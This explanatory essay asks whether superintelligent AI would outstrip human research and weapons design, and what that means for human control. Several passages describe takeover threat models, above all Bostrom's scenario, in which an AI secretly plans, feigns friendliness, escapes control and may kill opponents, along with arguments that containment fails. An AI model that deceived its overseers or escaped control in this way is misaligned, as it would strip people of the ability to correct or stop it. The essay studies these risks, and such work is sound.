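# Whether superintelligent AI will outstrip human science and weapons design, and what that means for human control

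## The claim and the steps it rests on

In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article in the British newspaper The Independent about the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The Hollywood film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, and they wanted readers to take its premise of highly intelligent machines seriously. They imagined AI beating the financial markets, inventing things ahead of human researchers, manipulating political leaders and "developing weapons we cannot even understand". They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

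The article was short and its reasoning brief. The four pointed out that no law of physics stops matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that a machine cleverer than its designers could improve its own design. Neither point concerns weapons, and they left open how a machine would get from scientific insight to a working weapon and what it would mean for people not to "understand" the result. They ended by complaining that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the arrival of superhuman AI, although humanity would prepare if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades. One of those institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, counted Hawking, Russell and Tegmark among its advisers and publicised the article under another title, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*.

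### From Good to Bostrom

The idea of a self-improving machine goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good expected the first such machine to be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This condition is odd because a machine that tells people how to control it is already cooperative. Good also suspected that people would lose track of the engineering, because later machines would all come from other machines and he could not guess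 what principles they would devise.

In his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed technologies that a superintelligent machine would probably develop quickly. The second, after very powerful computers, was advanced weaponry, which he thought could probably disarm a nuclear power safely.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made weapons part of a broader account of how an AI system could take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary from an online reading group on the book, lists six abilities that would help it do so: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Technology research is on the list because it can supply military force, surveillance and space transport. Bostrom counts an ability as one of these "superpowers" only if it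 substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so a system that was only better at inventing than any single laboratory would not qualify. But a system need not start with all six, since one that excels at AI research could use that skill to build the others.

Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that helps to improve itself. In the second phase, the AI contributes more to its own improvement than the researchers do. In the third, it makes a long-term plan in secret, pretends to be friendly and escapes human control if it needs to. In the last, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

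### Terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. *Superintelligence Reading Group* gives a similar definition from Bostrom, "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every field. A program that does nothing well except play chess or prove theorems is not a superintelligence, even if it does so better than any human.

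The capability gap is the difference in ability between an AI system and the people, or weaker AI systems, that supervise it. The comprehension gap is the difference between what a system can produce and how much of that people can understand. The two often grow together, but one can be large while the other is small. A brilliant mathematician might find a proof so short that a student can follow it, and a simple program can print a million lines of calculation that nobody will read.

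Human oversight means that people inspect, approve or stop what an AI system does. Control is the lasting ability to decide what the system does and to stop it. For example, a committee that approves every action of a system it cannot switch off has oversight but not control.

A misaligned system has aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. It need not be hostile, and greater intelligence will not necessarily correct its aims. Bostrom held that a system's intelligence does not determine its final goals, and that systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, above all acquiring resources. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, relies heavily on these two premises because together they explain why a system with a harmless-sounding goal might still come into conflict with people.

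### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the warning of 2014 looks like this:

1. AI systems come to surpass human scientists and engineers at research.
2. Their research yields new weapons that work.
3. People cannot understand those weapons.
4. Human oversight that relies on understanding fails.
5. People lose control.

Each line can be false even if the one above it is true, though it sounds as if it follows.

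Superhuman research need not yield weapons. A system might excel at theory, but building a weapon would still require materials, tests and factories, and sceptics doubt that science as a whole speeds up much when only the thinking gets faster. Owners might also use the system only for medicine. The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a broader objection in a review of Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom had argued that a comparatively small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over the physical world. Davis replied that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Perhaps, then, a supercomputer will have a far bigger brain than people but no dominion over them, like an elephant compared with a mouse. Members of the reading group answered that early humans did spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never managed, and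 that the later rise in human power came from knowledge accumulated over generations. The second answer partly supports Davis, since it makes raw intelligence less decisive. But it offers little comfort, because an AI system can absorb that knowledge too.

New weapons may also be fully understandable. If an AI system designs a cheaper guided missile or a computer worm that spreads faster, specialists can take it apart and see how it works, but it is just as dangerous. The comprehension gap adds a further problem only where the design rests on principles that people do not understand.

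Even then, oversight may survive. An official who could never work out the physics of a device may still understand what it would do to a city and refuse to build it. Verifying that a result or design does what its maker claims can also be far easier than coming up with it. It is also unclear whom the 2014 article means by "we". A weapon might baffle newspaper readers, the officers who have to face it, or every specialist alive, and a government trying to regulate it would face a very different situation in each case.

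Bostrom's argument contributes most to the last step, from failed oversight to lost control. People who cannot judge a system's designs can still keep it out of laboratories, cut it off from the internet, or switch it off under a rule they can apply without understanding those designs. Bostrom thought such containment unreliable against a superintelligence, because the system is likely to find ways of manipulating the world that its keepers have not thought to block. He concluded that only shaping the system's goals had a chance of working. That conclusion is strongest for a true superintelligence and much weaker for a system that surpasses people in physics but is mediocre at deceiving them.

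Each step could fail even if the earlier ones hold, so confidence in the whole chain should be lower than confidence in any single step. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given that all the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 33%. But that is the probability of only this route. People could also lose control through hacking or social manipulation, without any new weapon. Showing that exotic weapons are very hard to build would therefore answer the 2014 sentence about weapons, but it would not settle whether people would keep control.

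### Who uses the weapon

The five steps also fail to separate two dangers that call for different remedies. In one, a misaligned AI system develops a weapon and uses it for its own ends. In the other, the system follows its instructions, and a government, a company or a small group uses it to build a weapon and use it against everyone else. Bostrom had considered both by 2003. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he warned that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only a select group rather than humanity in general.

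The risk that people will misuse an obedient system depends on much less of the argument. Superhuman research and a working weapon are enough. Humans may be able to understand the weapon, provided the victims learn of it too late. Control in the strict sense never fails, because some people can still decide what the system does and stop it, but they are the wrong people or too few.

Measures that reduce one danger can increase the other. Training a system to obey its operators reliably is the obvious defence against a misaligned machine, but it also makes the system more useful to a junta. Confining powerful systems to a few guarded sites makes theft and escape harder, but it gives great power to whoever runs the sites. Both dangers can also be present at once, as when a military asks an apparently loyal system for a weapon that the military cannot understand. It is then relying on the loyalty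 being real, and in Bostrom's scenario a system that is secretly preparing to act against its operators looks just like a loyal one from outside.

### The warning in 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, holds one of the bleakest versions of the view. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding and methods. It defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including scientific and military ones. It cites the board game Go as evidence that machines will not stall at the human level, because AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. It also notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Go has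 fixed rules and an immediate result, and weapons research has neither, so the example is better evidence for superhuman thinking than for superhuman engineering. MIRI then argues that superintelligent systems would very probably pursue the wrong goals, with lethal results. This argument depends little on whether anybody could understand the systems' weapons.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer, sees supervision as the central problem. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his remarks in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety in Toronto. Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to ensure it stayed under control. He compared the human supervisor to a five-year-old in charge of an extremely tough adult, and said the real difference in intelligence could be much greater. The comparison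 illustrates the capability gap well, but it leaves out that humans build the AI and decide what it can access.

The lecturer that week was Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He helped to introduce reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He opened by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that in a takeover, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. If development went on as fast as possible, he put the chance at "something like a coin flip". On a podcast the following week, he put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence in that time unless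 the industry slows (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). These numbers do not contradict each other, because they cover different periods and assumptions. They are one well-placed researcher's estimates, and he stressed on the podcast that he spoke as a private citizen.

Christiano based part of his case on the surge of AI results in mathematics in October 2026. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he asked what would follow if the same thing happened in machine learning, the field that produces AI. He granted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power. He had also predicted that people would soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and would have to rely on AI systems to assess other AI systems. This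 comprehension gap in AI research would weaken oversight whether or not anyone builds a weapon.

Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, warned about AI and weapons at the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026. Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026) reports her saying that MI6 was tracking "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks" that AI might speed up the development of chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or access to them. ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) adds that she had rogue actors in mind, so this was a warning about the misuse of kinds of weapon that people already understand. But she also said that AI would imminently begin improving itself, and that the world needed mechanisms to ensure its capabilities "don't surge beyond our ability to oversee or control them".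 CIA director John Ratcliffe responded the same day from a defence conference in California. AsiaOne's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) reports him saying that AI was like any technology and that one wanted to make sure "that it's being properly directed for the right things", which is possible only if someone is able to direct it.

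## Where AI already exceeds human scientists, and where it does not

Research takes several skills: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, deriving what follows from it, designing an experiment, running it and judging the result. Hawking and his co-authors did not separate these skills when they imagined machines inventing things ahead of human researchers. By December 2026, AI systems were far better than human experts at deriving results in mathematics and slightly better at designing some computer experiments. People still did better in tests of choosing questions and judging results.

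### Deriving results

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of these problems and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about one in 17. That is a remarkably high yield for problems that human specialists had not solved, but the model could not be relied on to solve any particular one.

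The model needed little help. Almost all the results came from one AI agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders cannot tell how much guidance the other prompts contained. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of an average result very roughly between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a smaller release in August, put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, though people worked with the model to write the manuscripts.

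One result in the October collection, about the Riemann zeta function, took more than the standard procedure. The function's zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros that matter lie on a single vertical line, where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region around that line. The model's 199-page proof rules out every zero with a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). Tim Santens, a mathematician who responded in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a result "complete science fiction".

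OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day and revised 14 more, according to a Retraction Watch report cited in *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026). Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal at the frontier of mathematics. About 42% of the results came with a complete formal proof in the programming language Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Errors in the other results will take longer to find because someone has to read those results.

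Later in October OpenAI released a formal proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, without matter, is well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without knowing whether it was mathematically sound. The proof solves half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reported that a committee of five outside experts had accepted the proof. The committee also complained, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on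 which the proof rests.

Credit had also been disputed in September, when an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity, a point where the solution blows up, in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) dates the start of the effort to 1 September, a week before the announcement, and describes questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. Such disputes don't affect whether a proof is correct, but they matter for judging how much of the thinking the machine did, because finishing in a week is less impressive if people had already done the hardest part.

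Even so, the number of results is hard to dismiss. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in about six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic proved in November with the company's Claude models. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) found a similar jump in solutions to problems on Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems. She counts about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 for 2026, all with AI.

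Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was 21%. These figures do not support some people's suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can settle a problem through a long search without much insight.

These counts cover only problems that people had already stated precisely. An AI could solve all of them and still be unable to judge which problems are worth solving next.

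### Choosing questions and having ideas

Mathematicians posed the 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model. Pagel describes a similar division of labour elsewhere, in which AI agents propose a strategy, break the problem into smaller claims and abandon dead ends, while a human mathematician frames the question and guides the agents.

Anthropic has directly tested how well models choose research questions, using a benchmark called TASTE. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced AI safety researchers rated them. Anthropic used the ratings to build 92 pairs of proposals, and models had to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time at its highest effort setting, which is barely distinguishable from chance with only 92 pairs. Anthropic estimates that human researchers would choose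 correctly 77% of the time.

The human ratings are also an unreliable standard. The raters agreed with outside researchers only 53% of the time before they discussed their scores and Anthropic dropped the less confident ones. Nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to a discovery, so a model that disagreed with the panel may sometimes have been right.

AI's weakness at choosing research questions is less of an obstacle to a government that wants a weapon than to a misaligned system working for its own ends. The government can supply the question and needs only the answer from the AI, but the misaligned system would have to pick promising lines of research on its own.

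People have disputed for years whether models have ideas of their own, but results from 2026 show that models can solve problems that require creativity. The mathematician Daniel Litt had told Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that models "have not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required", which was a fair description at the time. OpenAI's October results then included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to improve even slightly on the approximations that standard methods give. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for most of her career. She said the paper containing the proof was horribly written and many of its citations were irrelevant, but that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", a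 mathematical construction that she called alien.

Other proofs reuse human ideas in unexpected places. Roman Sauer, another mathematician who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, has a favourite trick of replacing a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He found it in the model's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be more different. He had said that mathematicians have only a few tricks and keep reusing them. A model that has learned the published tricks of the whole profession can get further than Sauer without being more original than he is.

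In physics, an AI system has proposed a hypothesis that was then proved. Physicists had long assumed that certain quantities describing how gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, scatter are zero in the simplest approximation. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula for a special case where they are not zero, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. Physicists from four institutions were co-authors.

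When humans and AI work on a problem together, it can be impossible to say who had the idea. Epoch AI keeps a list of open mathematics problems and counts one as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. It refused to count one solution because an author said "it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. Another author credited some of the most important decisions to the humans.

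### Designing and running experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models design experiments when another AI agent does the programming. It uses eight research tasks in AI development, such as selecting data to train a language model or making a model resist malicious prompts. The details are secret so that no model can train on them. The model being tested, called the "Researcher", describes an experiment in words, reads the resulting report and decides what to try next. A second agent, the "Coder", writes the program and runs it on a single chip. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so that differences in the models' programming skill don't affect their results. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

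For comparison they recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field. They then worked with the same Coder and the same budgets, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. The main measure is a ratio:

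compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs to reach a given score ÷ chip time the model needs to reach it

A model that takes 20 hours to reach a score that takes a human expert 40 hours has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, averaged 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks, one of which Opus 5.5 refused, and results differed greatly between them. A run cost an average of $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including salary.

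Jaffe and Sherburn found that the leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But a measure based only on the final score, regardless of how much chip time a model used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The trends can differ because a model may reach the human expert's level much sooner than its predecessor did and then get only a little further. The slower trend matters more for the 2014 warning, because "out-inventing human researchers" means reaching results that people do not reach, while the multiplier mostly measures how quickly a model reaches the human result.

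The experiments also contained little that was new. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model search the literature and sort 540 of the models' chosen solutions by originality. Most of the successful ones combined published methods, some changed a method's structure, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. They also checked about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, including failures, and again found nothing invented. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their solutions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined existing methods and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip may not provide enough time or computing power to invent something new.

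Because the Coder was the same in every run, the main result does not show whether Opus 5.5 could carry out a whole project. In one check, Jaffe and Sherburn had the older Opus 4.8 both design and program its experiments. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through a separate Coder, a difference well within the noise. So an AI system can both design and run computer experiments. But every experiment in the study was a program on one chip. None required growing a cell culture or getting a difficult instrument to work, and leading AI research itself uses many chips in parallel.

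### Judging results

Transcripts from the same study show that the human experts still experimented more carefully. The strongest of them first measured how much a score varied by chance, and later threw out any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also packed several training runs into one experiment, whereas the humans usually changed one thing at a time. A model might acquire these basic scientific habits fairly easily. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced another model, Opus 5.0, to think longer between experiments, it often wrote numerical predictions in advance and listed conditions for stopping early. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

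A scientist with good judgement can also guess how experiments will turn out and avoid running pointless ones. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from the study, along with the results of earlier experiments in the same run, and asked them to predict the score. Current models have closed about half the gap between the crudest guess, that the last score will repeat, and the best prediction that random variation allows. At the present rate they would close 90% of it in October 2030, which is slow compared with the rest of the study.

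Epoch AI has tested models' judgement on its own daily work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes giving models jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and holding them to the standards Epoch expects of people. In an earlier attempt in February, models failed every task drawn from one researcher's work. By October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

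*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82% in the November round. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

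Epoch is only one organisation, and it was grading the kind of work it does itself. The score also rose by 17 points between one Fable model and the next, so it may not stay below the standard for long. The most worrying fault is the models' preference for their own output, because a researcher with mediocre ideas will improve by trying many only if they can recognise a good one.

### Diagnosis

Diagnosis combines several of these skills, since a doctor must form hypotheses, choose tests and decide when the evidence is good enough. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft had its AI system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians work through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time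 and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and they scored 47%.

The gap is large even on the typical cases, but a hospital would ask specialists rather than generalists about its strangest patients, and a panel of the right specialists would presumably have scored above 36%. Each case also had a known answer, so the system had to find which existing disease fitted the evidence. That is valuable and difficult, but it does not require discovering a new disease.

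### Why mathematics came first

AI developers get quick, exact feedback in mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof without a human judge. They can let a model attempt a problem many times, check each attempt automatically, and train the model to do more of what worked. After training, the model can use the same check to discard a failed proof and quickly try again. Automatic tests give similar feedback on code. By contrast, a biologist studying ageing in mice may wait two years for one noisy result.

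AI's early success within mathematics was also narrow. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described AI's greatest successes in the field as answers to problems posed by one mathematician, Paul Erdős, and mathematicians were asking what made his problems unusual. The range had widened by the end of November, when Pagel's list of solved problems included number theory, algebra, fluid dynamics and computational complexity.

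AI models that are strong in mathematics are still not always equally strong in other subjects, even software engineering. Lee compares scores on Epoch's capabilities index in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. These differences are small, and a model near the top in one subject is near the top in the other.

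Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the models without clear feedback, which is closer to ordinary science. In four tasks, they hid the scoring method and told the models only that a score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the weaker Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The models tried to compensate by building their own tests, and Opus 5.0 was better at this. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison was unfair to the models because the human experts had been able to see their scores. If the drop is real, vague goals reduce a model's efficiency by about half, and a few months of progress at the recent rate would make up for that.

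Like the gluon formula, most physics results of 2026 were theoretical. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. On 25 November, the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity he had developed over months with GPT-6 Astra, according to Pagel. Theorists can check whether its mathematics is consistent, but only measurements can show whether gravity behaves that way.

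Biology and engineering are even further from the conditions that helped AI in mathematics. A drug that looks right on a computer may still poison the liver for reasons nobody thought to include in the problem, whereas a proof is finished once it passes its check. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. This definition excludes physical work, and he finds that the model also falls well behind people on parts of many computer tasks.

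Even a spectacular theoretical result may have no practical use at first. Aaronson knew of no direct practical application for any of the 372 October results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. It breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, but reduces the number of steps only from about n log n to about n (log n)^0.9999999999999. He did not expect anyone to use it soon. He had no doubt that some of the new ideas would prove useful once human mathematicians understood them, unless people were content to leave the understanding to AI as well.

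## How fast science can go when thinking is cheap

A chemist with a brilliant idea still has to order materials, run the reaction and measure the product. A superintelligence would face the same delays. How far it could get ahead of people depends on how much of research is thinking, and on how much time better thinking can save on the rest.

### A formula for the speed-up

Computer engineers use a rule called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. The same rule works for a research project:

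S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the project's time spent thinking, s is how many times faster AI makes the thinking, and S is how many times faster the whole project becomes.

If thinking makes up 60% of a project that would take people ten years, an AI system that thinks 1,000 times as fast as they do would cut the six years of thinking to about two days, but four years of physical work would remain. If thinking makes up 95% of the project, only six months of physical work would remain.

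| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.6 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 95% | 17 months | 6 months | 6 months |

For the first project, a tenfold speed-up in thinking brings most of the benefit. Going from a thousandfold speed-up to ten-millionfold, the advantage MIRI cites for transistors over neurons, would save only two more days. However clever the AI is, the overall speed-up S cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), which is 2.5 for the first project and 20 for the second. At those limits, laboratories would complete 25 and 200 years of human-paced research in a decade.

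The 60% figure is realistic for laboratory science, since researchers in fields such as biology and chemistry spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions and modelled what would happen if AI took over all non-physical work. In the model, output on the same budget rises three- to fourfold in laboratory fields and up to 16-fold in computing, mathematics and statistics. The laboratory estimate is above the formula's limit of 2.5, perhaps because money saved on thinking could pay for more experiments. With AI's present abilities, the modelled gain is 1.41-fold in chemistry and about twofold in computing.

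Some fields involve no physical work. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, gives the example of a long-running contest to find the largest possible networks under certain limits on their connections. Between January and early October 2026, new records replaced old ones 192 times, in 80 of the contest's 126 categories. He cautions that the older records are incomplete and that the timing does not prove AI was responsible.

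### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, physical work takes as long as it did before. Adding a term p, for how many times faster the physical work becomes, removes this restriction:

S = 1 / ((1 − f)/p + f/s)

If p is 4, the first project takes about one year instead of four. Most of the disagreement over the speed of future science is about how large p can get.

Laboratories can raise it by running experiments side by side, which helps most when no experiment depends on the result of another. Studying ten thousand mice instead of ten will reveal more about ageing, but the mice will still age at the same rate. AI could also choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. In TasteVal, the test of experiment design described earlier, the best model needed less than half the chip time of the best human expert. The same proportional reduction in laboratory work would cut the four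 years to about 21 months.

Simulation can replace some experiments. DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and expects simulations to rule out many candidates before anyone tests them. But people can trust a simulation only where measurements have shown it matches reality, so he thinks good measurements, old and new, will become more valuable.

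Automated laboratories are the most direct remedy for slow experiments, but their range is still narrow. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that they mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, that work with animals is much harder to automate, and that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Cost also limits the use of robots in general. According to Anthropic's *Can we predict the jobs robots will do?* (2026), robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. This projection is a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do, because a superintelligence might design much cheaper robots,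 and a government that badly wants a weapon can ignore the cost.

DeBardeleben considers the objection that capable AI would ease all these bottlenecks, because choosing experiments and interpreting their results also require reasoning. He accepts that it would help, but argues that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made. He also warns that many promising projects may all rest on the same mistaken assumption, in which case a very efficient system would spend its laboratory time refining work based on that mistake.

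### The case for a century in a decade

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks people greatly underestimate how much a superintelligence could infer from little data. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), humanity plays the part of the AI. The stars begin to flicker at one bit per second, and an Earth whose average IQ is 140 tries to decode the pattern. After seven weeks the scientists have 4.2 million bits, which form the first of a series of pictures that arrive ten years apart. From these pictures they work out the physics of another universe, whose inhabitants are slow and not very bright. The humans eventually get onto the aliens' version of the internet, trick one of them into mixing some vials and use the result to build molecular machines. For the aliens, only three days have passed since the first conversation.

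The story's mathematics is sound. One bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities on average, so 30 well-chosen bits could single out one hypothesis in a billion. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a later summary, illustrates the lesson with Einstein, who used evidence better than other physicists but was still "extremely inefficient in an absolute sense".

However, data can answer a question only if different answers would produce different data. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame, though it might not favour that theory over others. Relativity changes the apple's fall by roughly a billionth, which no webcam could show. To test the theory, the AI would need other data, such as observations of Mercury's orbit. In practice it would start with the whole scientific literature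 rather than three frames. This strengthens Yudkowsky's case, because archives may contain the evidence for many discoveries that nobody has had time to make.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) base their case on the quantity of thinking, and measure AI research effort by how many human researchers it would take to match it. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They calculated that, on early 2025 trends, AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability became about ten times cheaper each year while the computing power for running models grew 2.5-fold. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will therefore grow far faster than 4% a year.

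Progress will grow more slowly than effort, because discoveries get harder to find as a field matures and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an economic model that allows for both effects, and estimate that a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold rise in total research effort. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, giving a required rise of 10,000-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which is a thousand times the required rise.

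The weakest part of this argument is the factor of ten for experiments and equipment. If physical work takes a fixed amount of time, even a thousand times as much thinking barely helps. The conclusion holds only if extra thinking keeps making physical work faster or less necessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to, because AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. Investors would also have strong reasons to pay for more laboratories, staffed at first by humans and later by robots.

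They also point out that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could make up for slower fields. This supports their headline claim but makes it less informative about weapons, because a century's worth of progress, averaged across fields, could consist largely of software and theory while rocket engines improved at a rate closer to their usual pace.

Even so, uneven acceleration would be hard on the people in charge. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Human brains would not have sped up, so it would have been like living through the original century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

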